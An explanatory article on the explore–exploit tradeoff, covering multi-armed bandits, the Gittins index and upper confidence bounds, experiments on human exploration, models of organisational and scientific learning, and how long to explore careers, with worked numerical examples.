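# The explore–exploit tradeoff in choosing careers, causes and research agendas

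## What does the mathematics of exploring and exploiting say?

The explore–exploit tradeoff is a problem in statistics, computer science and decision theory. It arises when someone chooses repeatedly among options of unknown quality and learns about an option only by choosing it. Exploring means choosing an option mainly to learn which options are best. Exploiting means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence, for its direct benefit. Statisticians first studied the problem for medical trials, and companies now use the resulting methods to choose advertisements and website layouts. Brian Christian and Tom Griffiths explained the mathematics to general readers in *Algorithms to Live By* (2016). Writers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, have since applied the ideas to careers, charitable causes and research.

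Suppose a diner who has moved to a new town knows one restaurant that serves a good meal six times in ten, and another has just opened that she knows nothing about. If she cares only about tonight, she should go to the one she knows. But trying the new one risks only one evening, and if it is better, she can go back all year. On her last night in town, she would have no chance to use what she learned. The case for trying the new restaurant therefore depends on her horizon, the number of dinners left at which she can use what she learns.

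Mathematicians model such choices as a multi-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A player faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payoffs. Each pull reveals only the payoff of the arm the player chose.

William Thompson studied a version in 1933, with patients and treatments in place of gamblers and machines. *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation* (Niño-Mora, 2010) repeats the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so wore out Allied analysts during the war that someone proposed dropping it over Germany, as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". Herbert Robbins revived the problem in 1952 and proved the modest result that staying with an arm after a win and switching after a loss beats choosing at random. Richard Bellman and others could in principle solve such problems by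 working backwards from the last pull, but the number of equations grows exponentially with the number of arms.

John Gittins and D. M. Jones published a solution to one important version in 1974, and Gittins developed it in a 1979 paper. Gittins had been advising Unilever on how to divide money between researching new drugs and marketing existing ones, Christian says in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Brian Christian on computer science algorithms that tackle fundamental and universal problems* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins instead worked out how slowly a player's losses can grow.

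### The Gittins index

Gittins and Jones assumed that play goes on without a fixed end and that later payoffs count for less. The discount factor is the weight on the next payoff relative to the present one. In *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, Katehakis and Derman (1985) interpreted this factor as the probability that the game continues after each pull. At a factor of 0.75, a player can expect 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 pulls in all. A factor of 0.5 gives two expected pulls, and 0.9 gives ten.

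The Gittins index of an arm is the sure payoff per pull that would make a person indifferent between it and the arm, given that the person may abandon the arm at any time. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives the equivalent formula:

index = the highest achievable value of (expected discounted payoff until stopping) ÷ (expected discounted number of pulls until stopping)

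The maximum is over all rules for when to stop. Gittins and Jones proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index gives the greatest expected total payoff. The theorem requires geometric discounting, in which the weight on payoffs shrinks by the same factor with each pull. It also requires that pulling one arm gives no information about the others, and that an arm changes only when the player pulls it. Under these conditions, the player can compute each arm's index separately, which splits one very large problem into many small ones.

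Singla (2022), in *Gittins' Index Theorem*, proves the result by imagining that a casino charges a gambler a fee for each pull. An arm's index is the highest fee at which a gambler who is free to stop can still break even. When bad results make the fee too high, the casino lowers it just enough to keep the gambler playing and never raises it again. On average, no strategy earns more than the fees it incurs, and the index rule earns exactly that much. Since later amounts count for less, the best order for the fees is from highest to lowest, which is the order the index rule produces.

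A small case can be worked by hand. An untried arm pays 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and every success rate is equally likely, so the first pull is worth 0.5 on average. The alternative is a sure payoff of λ per pull. Suppose the player pulls the arm once, keeps it forever after a success, and takes λ forever after a failure. One success raises the expected success rate to 2/3. At a discount factor of 0.75 a permanent stream is worth four times its payoff per pull, so this plan and the sure payoff are equally good when

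4λ = 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.5 × 4 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 4λ)

The right-hand side comes to 1.5 + 1.5λ, which gives λ = 0.60. A player should therefore turn down a sure 0.59 per pull in favour of an unknown arm that yields 0.50 on average. The same calculation gives a λ of about 0.56 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.64 at 0.9, so the unknown arm is worth more when the horizon is longer.

These figures are lower bounds because the plan keeps the player on the arm after one success, however badly it does later, and a player who can still leave does better. Katehakis and Derman computed the exact values, which the table shows per pull next to the hand-worked ones.

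| Discount factor | Hand-worked bound, untried arm | Exact index, untried arm | Exact index after 1 win and 1 loss | Exact index after 2 wins and 2 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.559 | 0.536 | 0.526 |
| 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.576 | 0.555 |
| 0.9 | 0.636 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.600 |

*The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) defines the premium for what a player might learn from an arm as its index minus its expected immediate payoff. Every arm in the table has an expected payoff of 0.5, so its premium is the amount by which its index exceeds 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.75, the index is 0.6211 for the untried arm, 0.5760 after one win and one loss, and 0.5554 after two of each, so four pulls remove more than half of the premium.

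Published tables of the index are easy to misread because their row and column numbers are the counts of wins and losses plus one. The extra win and loss represent the starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely. *Gittens Index*, a page on statistics.com, labels the same numbers as plain wins and losses, so it gives 0.7465 for an arm with two wins in three pulls. The correct figure is 0.6607, and 0.7465 is for an arm with one win and no losses. Weber's slides contain the same mistake, but the conclusion of his example still holds when it is corrected. At a factor of 0.9, a drug with two successes and three failures has an expected success rate of 0.43 and an index of 0.518. A drug with six successes and seven failures has a higher expected rate, 0.47, but an index of only 0.514. The doctor should give the next patient the first drug, because there is more left to learn about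 it.

Similarly, a long shot is worth more when its failure leaves the safer options open. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe a searcher who already holds a prize of 10 and can open either or both of two boxes at a cost of 1 each, keeping only the best prize. Box A has a 50% chance of holding 14, and box B has a 20% chance of holding 18. Otherwise, each is empty. A searcher looking only one step ahead would open A first, because it adds an average of 1 after the cost, while B adds 0.6. But starting with B is worth 11.4 on average and starting with A only 11.3, because the searcher can still open A if B is empty. The Gittins indices, 13 for B and 12 for A, correctly rank B first.

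### Regret and the upper confidence bound

Computing a Gittins index requires a discount factor and a prior belief about every arm. Lai and Robbins avoided both by measuring regret, the payoff lost by not choosing the best arm from the start. If the best arm's average payoff is μ*, regret after T pulls is T × μ* minus the total expected payoff of the arms chosen.

Some regret is unavoidable because a good arm may begin with a run of bad luck, so the player has to occasionally retry arms that look worse. Lai and Robbins proved that, for any rule that performs reasonably well whatever the true averages are, regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of T. For two arms with normally distributed payoffs of variance 1, whose averages differ by Δ, the bound is about 2 ln(T)/Δ when T is large. Going from a thousand pulls to a million only doubles this figure.

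One simple rule that achieves logarithmic growth is the upper confidence bound. The player scores each arm by its plausible best case and pulls the arm with the highest score. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the usual score for arm j is

average payoff of arm j + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n is the number of pulls so far and n_j is the number that went to arm j. Suppose a diner has eaten out 100 times. She has gone 90 times to a restaurant that succeeds 70% of the time and 10 times to one that has succeeded 50% of the time. The first scores 0.70 + 0.32 = 1.02 and the second 0.50 + 0.96 = 1.46, so she returns to the second. If it keeps disappointing her, its bonus shrinks and she goes less often. Christian calls the idea "the rational case for optimism".

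The two approaches are nearly equivalent when the player is patient. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) shows that, for arms with normally distributed payoffs and a discount factor γ close to 1, the Gittins index almost equals the γ-quantile of the player's beliefs about the arm's average payoff. When γ is 0.99, the index is roughly the value that the player thinks the average has a 1% chance of exceeding.

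Someone who will hold ten or twenty jobs in a lifetime can borrow the formula's optimism about less-tried options, but its exact bonuses are too large for so few trials. After ten pulls, an arm tried once has a bonus of 2.15 and an arm tried four times has a bonus of 1.07. The difference exceeds the whole range of possible payoffs, so the player must return to the first arm even if it failed on its only trial and the other succeeded every time.

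### Why a fixed trial period does worse

The most natural plan, which computer scientists call explore-then-commit, is to explore for a set period and then keep to the apparent winner for good. But the trial period leaves some fixed chance of picking the wrong arm, and a player who does so loses reward on every later pull, so regret grows in proportion to T rather than log T. A player who instead explores at random with a steadily falling probability can still discover the error, and with a suitable schedule has only logarithmic regret.

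*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) calculates how much committing adds to regret when there are two arms with normally distributed payoffs. The table shows the lowest achievable regret over a long horizon, in multiples of ln(T)/Δ.

| | Trial of fixed length, then commit | Trial that ends when the evidence is strong enough, then commit | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
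| Player knows the gap Δ | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Player does not know the gap | logarithmic regret impossible | 4 | 2 |

A player who does not know the gap cannot tell how long a fixed trial should be. Ending the trial once the evidence is strong enough solves that problem, but regret is still twice what it needs to be. A wrong commitment would leave the player with the worse arm for all the remaining pulls, so the player needs very strong evidence before committing, and half of the pulls made while gathering it go to the worse arm. A player who never commits can favour the leading arm early and still check the other.

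The factor of two depends on details of the set-up. Garivier and colleagues assume that the player alternates evenly between the arms during the trial. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates their bounds and repeats their reason for the restriction. Without it, an index rule could run a trial that never ended and still count as explore-then-commit, so the penalty would vanish by definition. In *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020), a player who explores and commits twice reaches the optimal long-run rate. When all but one of the arms are equally good, Garivier and colleagues find that the relative penalty shrinks as arms are added, from a factor of 2 with two arms to about 1.3 with ten.

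The short run matters most for human decisions, and the ranking can reverse there. In simulations with a gap of 0.2, Garivier and colleagues found that a trial with a flexible end did very well at first. It began to lose only when T × Δ² was much larger than 10, which for that gap means many more than 250 pulls, far more than the number of times anyone changes career. The theorem is therefore a good reason to stay open to correction after a choice, but only a weak argument against having a trial period at all.

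### From slot machines to a lifetime

In *Algorithms to Live By*, Christian and Griffiths concluded from these results that people should explore when young and exploit when old. Christian gave three reasons in the interview, using the example of a year in Spain. The first restaurant a newcomer tries is certain to be the best so far, the second has an even chance, and the odds keep falling. A discovery in the last week is worth less than one in the first, because fewer meals remain. The newcomer's favourite also gets better as they try more places. Christian suggested that infants' restless curiosity makes sense too, since they have some eighty years to use what they find.

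The rule of exploring early comes from problems with a known end, which Gittins's theorem does not cover. The theorem assumes geometric discounting, under which the expected horizon never shortens, so a 70-year-old player should treat an arm exactly as a 20-year-old would, given the same record. Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt showed in 1985 that the theorem fails under other patterns of discounting. Exploring early is still sound advice when the end is known, but the index does not give an exact timetable for it.

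Christian also named five assumptions of the standard bandit that real choices often violate.

The first is that losses are capped. A gambler who puts in a dollar can lose only that dollar, so an optimist's mistakes do little damage. If a machine might explode and kill the player, Christian said, the lower end of the confidence interval matters too. Ordinary negative payoffs are less of a problem, since they only shift the scale. Losses that end the game or shrink every later payoff, such as burnout or a ruined reputation, are more serious.

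The standard model also assumes immediate feedback. Christian's example of a good fit was a 1980s trial of a treatment for newborns with failing lungs. Doctors learned within minutes whether a child would live, so they could shift patients towards the better treatment while the trial was still running. When results take years, each pull uses up more of the horizon, and Christian advised relying less on the framework.

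The model assumes no penalty for switching between arms, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose the player in the hand-worked example loses c on entering the untried arm and c again on leaving it after a failure. At a discount factor of 0.75, λ then falls from 0.60 to 0.60 − 0.55c. A penalty of 0.18 each way, less than a fifth of the reward from one success, cancels the entire premium for that plan. At a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty must be about 0.52 to cancel the premium, because the player has longer to recover the loss.

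Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that with switching costs no index rule is optimal in general, even when every switch costs the same fixed amount. They argue that an index must be computed from one arm alone, whereas the value of the arm in use can depend on the alternative. That value has to reflect the cost of coming back if the player might leave and later return, but not if the alternative is so good that the player would never return. The index still works for the boxes above because their costs fall due only on the first visit. Manjari Asawa and Demosthenis Teneketzis proposed giving each arm two indices, one for staying and one for switching in, but according to *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* these only partly describe the best policy. Still, higher switching costs clearly call for less exploration and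 more patience with the current arm.

In the standard bandit problem, an option's payoffs stay fixed while the player tries other options. But in real life, restaurants lose their chefs and whole fields of work decline. Whittle called bandits "restless" if their arms can change while idle. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control* (1999) that finding the best policy for restless bandits is complete for polynomial space. That makes the problem at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Christian called it "NP-complete" in the interview, which understates the difficulty unless the two classes of problem turn out to be the same.

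Good approximations exist. Whittle proposed scoring each arm by the charge per period for working on it that would leave a player indifferent between working on it and leaving it idle. Niño-Mora reports that policies based on this score are very often nearly optimal in experiments, though the score does not exist for every restless arm. As a rough guide, a player should explore more when the options change faster, because old evidence goes out of date sooner.

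The last assumption is that actions don't change the environment. Gittins's theorem allows an arm to change when the player pulls it, so it covers skills that grow with practice, although Christian counted these among the things the bandit model handles badly. In an example from Singla that resembles an apprenticeship, each pull has a reward of −1 and a 1% chance of opening a state in which every later pull has a reward of 10. Playing is better than doing nothing when the discount factor is above 10/11, which corresponds to about eleven expected pulls.

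The theorem does exclude cases where an action alters the other options. Christian's example was an aid programme that hands out free wheat and destroys the local wheat economy. Such cases require a general Markov decision process, a model in which each action can change the whole situation the player faces next. Scully and Terenin see little hope of saying much in general about the best policy for these processes.

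## Do people and groups explore too little?

In one of the first experiments on the question, people explored far too much. In 1966 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards gave participants a box with two lights, one of which came on more often than the other. On each of 1,000 trials, a participant could either watch which light came on, which earned nothing, or bet on a light without seeing the result. A correct bet won five cents and a wrong one lost five. The best plan was to watch about 38 times and then bet on the more frequent light on every remaining trial, but participants watched 505 times on average.

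The best number of observations depends on how much more often one light comes on than the other. Tversky and Edwards used a 60:40 split for some participants and 70:30 for others. A player who fixes the number of observations in advance does best with about 37 at 70:30 and about 100 at 60:40, so participants watched too often with both splits. Someone who watched 505 times had only 495 trials left for betting and gave up nearly half of the available winnings.

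In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Robert Wiblin objected that the set-up was too artificial to reveal much about ordinary life. A diner who tries a new restaurant still gets dinner, but these participants earned nothing while they explored. They also got no feedback on their bets, so the best plan meant pressing a button 962 times without learning anything. The lack of earnings during exploration cannot justify what the participants did, since it was a reason to observe less, but it may explain why habits from ordinary life served them badly.

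Christian agreed with these objections. He had already suggested that the participants may not have believed the odds were fixed, since psychologists often deceive their subjects. They may have acted as if they faced a restless bandit, whose payoffs can change unobserved. That would explain why they kept switching between watching and betting instead of doing all their watching first. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* reports support for this in Tversky and Edwards's data, where participants who wrongly believed that the odds changed watched more often.

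*Information versus reward in a changing world* (Navarro and Newell, 2014) tested this explanation on 108 online workers, who each played five games of 50 trials. The lights' odds stayed fixed for one group and occasionally reversed for the other. The paper fitted people's choices with a model of a player who expects the odds to change now and then, and so grows less confident while betting blind and eventually looks again. People whose odds never changed behaved as if they expected a change on 3.5% of trials. In the other group, the odds changed on 1.6% of trials, but people behaved as if the rate were 7.5%.

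In a simulated game, wrongly expecting the odds to change did less harm than wrongly expecting them to stay fixed. When the odds were fixed, a player who expected changes scored 21 points, against 29 for one who trusted the odds. When the odds did change, the suspicious player scored 15 and the trusting one lost 11. People who seem to explore too much in a stable laboratory game may therefore be following a habit that is sensible elsewhere.

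### Responding to the horizon

In the mathematical models, it is best to explore more when more choices remain. To test whether people do this, an experimenter has to separate a wish to learn from carelessness, since either can lead someone to pick an option that looks worse. People also tend to choose good options more often, so the options they know least about are usually the ones that have looked bad.

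Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, designed the "horizon task" to solve both problems. A participant chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payoffs. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the participant then has either one free choice or six. In some games the dictated choices show one machine once and the other three times. If people pick the less familiar machine more often when six choices remain than when only one does, they are seeking information. In other games the dictated choices show each machine twice, so neither offers more information. If people pick the machine with the lower average more often when six choices remain, that is a sign of random exploration.

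Wilson and colleagues found that both kinds of exploration increased when six choices remained. People therefore adjust in the right direction, but the task is a poor guide to whether they explore enough. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, ran a shorter version without an on-screen record of past payoffs. Their participants tended to avoid the less familiar machine when one choice remained, and mostly just stopped avoiding it when six remained. In their games, trying that machine first never changed which one looked better on the evidence, so participants had nothing to gain from exploring. With payoffs from an earlier study, trying it first improved the player's judgement in only 9.3% of the longer games with unequal information.

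### Rare treasures and rare disasters

People make predictable mistakes when most results of exploring differ from the average result. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev (2013) showed 20 students a grid of 144 unmarked keys and gave them 100 choices in each of two games. A key paid or cost something only the first time a student pressed it. After that it paid zero, so pressing an old key was always safe.

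In the "rare treasures" game, pressing a new key lost 1 shekel nine times in ten and won 10 shekels otherwise, for an average gain of 0.1. The best policy was to press a new key every time. The "rare disasters" game reversed the signs, so new keys lost 0.1 on average and the best policy was never to press one. The students knew none of this in advance. By the last 20 trials, they were pressing new keys 31% of the time in the rare treasures game and 69% in the rare disasters game. Fifteen of the 20 students explored more in the game where exploring lost money on average.

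Random error cannot explain this result, because people making random errors would still explore more in the game that rewarded exploration. Teodorescu and Erev attribute the result to people's reliance on a few remembered experiences. A sample of five new keys has a 59% chance of containing no treasure, so exploring usually looks unrewarding even when it is worthwhile on average. For the same reason, people easily overlook a rare danger. The experiment was small and the stakes were low, but Teodorescu and Erev cite a similar pattern in a simulated apartment search, where Rami Zwick and colleagues found in 2003 that people searched too little when searching was free and too much when it was costly.

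### Is exploring a personality trait?

There is only weak evidence that some people are explorers by nature, a trait that could make advice to explore more or less depend on the person. In *Foraging, exploration, or search?*, von Helversen, Mata and colleagues (2018) gave 261 people three tasks: fishing in a series of ponds, playing a bandit and choosing a candidate from a pool of applicants. People behaved consistently across two versions of the same task, but no single tendency to explore accounted for their behaviour in all three tasks.

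Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, reached a similar result with 678 people, five tasks and four questionnaire measures. Hardly any measures of exploration correlated significantly across tasks, and those that did correlated at only 0.17 and 0.23. The questionnaires did not reliably predict behaviour either. Yet when 254 people returned a month later, their old and new scores on the same task correlated at 0.44 to 0.69, so people behaved stably within each task even though they showed no general tendency to explore.

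Witte and colleagues found a partial exception when they tested 175 people twice, six weeks apart, on three bandit tasks. Most individual measures were unstable, but combining the tasks revealed one stable characteristic, which correlated at 0.78 between sessions. It reflects how strongly differences in expected payoff guide a person's choices. People with better working memory scored higher on it, so it may partly measure skill at keeping track of payoffs. It did not correlate significantly with how adventurous people said they were. Someone who often orders new dishes has little reason to conclude that they also change jobs too readily.

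### Levitt's coin toss

Laboratory games cannot show whether people stay too long in jobs or relationships. The economist Steven Levitt studied such decisions by letting a coin toss influence them. According to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), he used his website to recruit people who were undecided about questions ranging from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair colour. Each person tossed a virtual coin that recommended either a change or the status quo, and Levitt later asked what they had done and how happy they were.

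*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) used coin tosses to recommend either a change or the status quo. People whose coin recommended a change were much more likely to make one, and were happier six months later, than people whose coin recommended the status quo. The coin divided people at random. Comparing people who changed with people who stayed would prove little, because those with better prospects may be more willing to leave.

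People could ignore the coin, so the difference between the two groups understates the effect on those who followed it. Suppose, for illustration, that the coin raised the share of people who changed by 20 percentage points and average happiness by 0.2 points. If the coin affected happiness only through the decision, the people who changed because of it gained one point on average. That assumption could be wrong if people also felt better for having followed a recommendation.

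The result conflicts with the usual theory of choice, in which people on the margin between two options should end up equally happy with either (press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo*, 2020). If those who change end up happier, people on the margin have been setting the bar for change too high. Levitt's rule of thumb for anyone who cannot decide is to choose change.

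This reasoning applies only to people who are already undecided. People content with their jobs had no reason to visit the site and would hardly have resigned because of a coin toss, so the experiment doesn't estimate what would happen if they quit. Even among the undecided, it measures the effect only on those whose decision depended on the coin, and people who let a website influence whether they divorce may be unusual.

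Missing answers are another weakness, because the benefit of changing would look too large if people who regretted a change were less likely to reply than people who regretted staying. Happiness was also self-reported, and someone who has just given up a job has a motive to believe it was the right choice. A change is not always exploration, since a person may leave a job for one they already know well. Levitt's experiment is good evidence that undecided people are too cautious, but it does not directly test whether they learn too little about their options.

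### How organisations lose their variety

People rarely explore alone. A new employee can adopt what an organisation already believes, which saves effort but also passes on the organisation's mistakes. The organisational theorist James March built a simple model of this exchange in 1991:

1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each either true or false. Fifty members start with random opinions about them, or with no opinion. The organisation has a shared set of beliefs, called its code, which starts out blank.
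2. In each period, a member who disagrees with the code on some fact adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability. This probability is the speed of socialisation.
3. The code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If those who disagree with it on a fact outnumber those who agree by k, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is its learning rate. With p = 0.5 and a majority of three, the chance is 87.5%.
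4. The process repeats until everyone agrees with the code. Learning then stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are wrong.

Fast socialisation produces early agreement but lowers final knowledge. Members who are right where the code is wrong give up their correct beliefs before the code can incorporate them. March found that final knowledge was highest when members adapted slowly to the code and the code adapted quickly to its best-informed members. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average learning speed.

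Some turnover helps for the same reason. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but they sometimes disagree with the code and are right. When socialisation was fast, a moderate rate of turnover raised the code's knowledge. When socialisation was slow, the organisation already had enough disagreement, and turnover only removed experienced members. Turnover matters more if reality changes, because an organisation whose members all agree cannot tell when its beliefs are outdated.

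The members of the organisation in March's model never test their beliefs against the world, so the model covers how to preserve useful disagreement but leaves out how people make new discoveries. His explanation for the drift towards exploitation is more general. Improving a familiar method usually produces results soon and reliably, while searching for a new one produces them late, if at all. An organisation that quickly moves money and people to whatever has just worked will therefore put too little into exploration. Practice also improves the familiar method, so a better but untried alternative looks worse when the two are first compared.

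Much of the benefit of exploring may also go to other people. Suppose that trying a new method takes an employee one hour and has a 10% chance of producing a discovery that saves four hours for each member of a five-person team, including the employee. The employee can expect to save only 0.4 hours, less than the hour spent, but the team as a whole can expect to save two. Each member would therefore prefer that someone else try the method. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris showed in 1999 that, in bandit problems where players can see one another's results, the temptation to leave exploration to others leads them to explore less than would be best for the group.

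### When scientists share too much

The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman used bandit problems to study a similar problem in research. In his 2007 model, scientists choose between an established method that succeeds half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new method and uses whichever method seems better. After each round of trials, the scientists update their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are connected to.

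Even if the new method is better, it can produce a run of poor results by chance. If every scientist sees all the results, everyone may drop the method, and once nobody uses it, no further evidence can correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, some are likely to miss the poor results and keep using it. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities settled on the better method more often, though they took longer.

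Zollman later illustrated the danger with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients reported no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that scientists with stubborn initial beliefs could also keep a community from dropping a good method too early. But when stubborn scientists also communicated poorly, they failed to agree even when the evidence was good.

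Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that the benefit of limited communication depends heavily on the model's parameter values. Limiting communication helps when the problem is hard, meaning there are few scientists, small samples or very little difference between the methods. Otherwise the benefit shrinks or disappears, and the main remaining difference is that well-connected communities learn faster.

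If the new method succeeds 50.1% of the time, a batch of 1,000 trials has about a 46% chance of producing fewer than 500 successes, which would make the method look worse than it is. At a success rate of 55%, the chance is below one in a thousand. When the evidence is that clear, a community is unlikely to be harmed by sharing too much of it. Applying Zollman's result to a real field therefore requires knowing how hard its problems are, and researchers at the frontier seldom know that in advance.

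Organisations, like the students with their keys, can explore too little or too much. Teodorescu and Erev report that Daniel Levinthal and March argued in 1993 that firms spend too little on research when most of their past attempts have failed, and explore too much when new technologies keep looking promising but then disappoint in use. So there is no general answer to whether people explore too little. They probably do when most attempts fail but a rare success would make up for the failures, or when the benefits go mainly to others. They are more likely to explore too much when trying new things is usually pleasant but occasionally disastrous.

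## How long should someone try out careers before settling?

In *Career exploration*, 80,000 Hours advises people who want their work to do good to treat exploration as a top priority for 5–20% of their careers, or two to eight years out of 40. It suggests doing most of this early, because young people have more years left to use what they learn, know less about which work suits them, and can easily try things through internships and short jobs that are harder to get later.

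80,000 Hours values a job partly for what it teaches someone about which career to choose later. It also counts the job's immediate benefits and the "career capital" it builds, meaning skills, contacts and reputation. Someone who is fairly sure they don't want to stay in accounting may gain career capital from an accounting job, but will learn little about where to settle.

80,000 Hours usually recommends pursuing "upside options". A person ranks the available paths by how much good each would do if it went unusually well, for example in the best 10% of outcomes, and tries the top one. If it goes well they stay, and otherwise they move to the next. 80,000 Hours suggests judging paths by the best 5% of outcomes at the start of a career, later by the best 20%, and eventually by the most likely outcomes.

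This resembles the upper confidence bound, which also favours options with a high plausible best case. By Russo's approximation, judging by the best 5% suits a player who expects about 20 more pulls, and judging by the best 20% suits one who expects about five. The approximation is rough for so few pulls, but it supports becoming less optimistic as fewer pulls remain.

The alternative is to plan several trials in an order that keeps options open. A student might take a gap year, do several internships and spend a year or two on something unusual after graduating. If that fails, they can return to a standard path through graduate school. 80,000 Hours also suggests trying business before nonprofits, because moving in the other direction is harder. It considers this plan a bigger sacrifice than pursuing an upside option right away, since the person goes years without committing to anything.

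### The 37% rule

80,000 Hours bases its range of two to eight years loosely on the secretary problem. In that problem, an employer interviews applicants one at a time in random order, can compare each only with those already seen, and must accept or reject each on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best applicant, the employer should reject the first 37% and then take the next one who beats all of them.

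To see why, suppose the employer automatically rejects a share x of a large pool. If the best applicant appears after a share s has gone by, the employer will still be looking only if the best of the earlier applicants was among those automatically rejected. The chance of that is x/s. Averaging over all positions gives

chance of hiring the best applicant = x × ln(1/x)

Rejecting the first 1/e of the options, or about 37%, gives the highest chance of success, which is also about 37%. Rejecting the first 20% does only slightly worse, succeeding 32% of the time, but rejecting the first 10% succeeds only 23% of the time.

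The rule assumes that searching has no downside and that the second-best option is worth no more than the worst. 80,000 Hours argues that correcting these assumptions greatly reduces the time to spend exploring. The effect of the second correction depends on the number of options. Suppose applicants' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an employer wants to hire someone of the highest quality on average. With 100 applicants, the employer should automatically reject only the first nine, which yields an average of 0.90, against 0.80 for rejecting the first 37. With ten applicants, which is closer to the number of jobs in a lifetime, the employer should reject the first two instead of the first three, and the gain is less than 0.01. For careers, it is therefore more important to correct for the downsides of searching.

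People can also return to an option they passed over, which favours exploring longer. An employer who can keep two applicants in reserve until the end has a 59% chance that one of them is the best, and keeping three raises the chance to 73%. *The Secretary Problem and Academic Careers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) compares academic careers to these more forgiving versions of the secretary problem, but it overstates the chance as above 90% for a shortlist of three to five, when even a shortlist of five gives only 88%.

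80,000 Hours mentions several other corrections. People become more productive with age, so they lose less by exploring early, but later benefits may deserve less weight. People also know something about careers before trying them. 80,000 Hours thinks that, together, the corrections reduce exploration well below 37%, but it does not say how much each one matters. Its range of 5–20% is a judgement and cannot be derived from the secretary problem.

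### When exploring pays for itself

A simpler calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose someone has H years left and spends t of them exploring, during which they achieve nothing else. They have a chance p of finding a path k times as good as their current best option, and otherwise return to that option. Exploring pays when

(H − t)(1 + p(k − 1)) > H

With a 20% chance of finding a path twice as good, the limit is one-sixth of the remaining time. That is 6.7 years for someone with 40 years left and eight months for someone with four. In the table, p stays at 20% and k varies.

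| How many times as good the new path is | Limit with 40 years left | Limit with 4 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.6 years | 4 months |
| 2 | 6.7 years | 8 months |
| 5 | 17.8 years | 21 months |
| 10 | 25.7 years | 31 months |

These limits are the most time the search could be worth, so anyone who can find the better path sooner should stop sooner. A year of exploring is worthwhile if the chance of finding a path twice as good is above 2.6% with 40 years left, or above 33% with four years left.

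80,000 Hours says that finding a path twice as good would justify spending up to half a career on the search. The formula gives the same answer only if the search is certain to succeed. 80,000 Hours also believes that some paths do 10 or 100 times as much good as others. If the better path is 10 times as good (k = 10), a ten-year search in a 40-year career is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 4%. The case for long exploration therefore depends mostly on whether such large differences exist and whether a person can find the better paths.

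The person must also recognise the better path after trying it. If they notice it only half the time, the limit for k = 2 falls from 6.7 years to 3.6. If they also have a 10% chance of settling by mistake on a path half as good as their old one, the limit falls to 1.9 years. People are more likely to misjudge how much good a job does than whether they enjoy it, because the effects of policy work or research may take years to appear. However, people usually achieve something while exploring. If trial jobs are half as valuable as ordinary work, the original limit rises from 6.7 years to 11.4.

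### What happens to people who explore

*Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) looked for hot streaks in the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a period in which a person produces several highly successful works close together, as measured by auction prices, film ratings or citations. The researchers used software to group each person's works by style or topic. A period was classed as exploration if the person's work was more varied than their average, and as exploitation if it was less varied.

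Hot streaks were unusually likely to begin when a person moved from varied work to focused work. The chance was 20.5% above the baseline for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. The painter Jackson Pollock, for example, tried an unusual range of styles before concentrating on his drip paintings between 1946 and 1950. Exploration without later focus was less likely than average to lead to a hot streak, and so was focus without earlier exploration.

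The pattern fits the advice to explore and then commit, but success may also cause focus, since a painter whose new style sells has good reason to keep using it. Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations and found that none could account for the pattern alone, but they could not assign people to explore. They also studied changes of style or topic within one occupation, usually measured over two years, so their results are better evidence for trying several research topics than for trying law after medicine.

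In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. Papers closest to that earlier work had about a 7% chance of being among the most-cited 5%, while those furthest from it had about a 2% chance. The gap appeared across fields and career stages.

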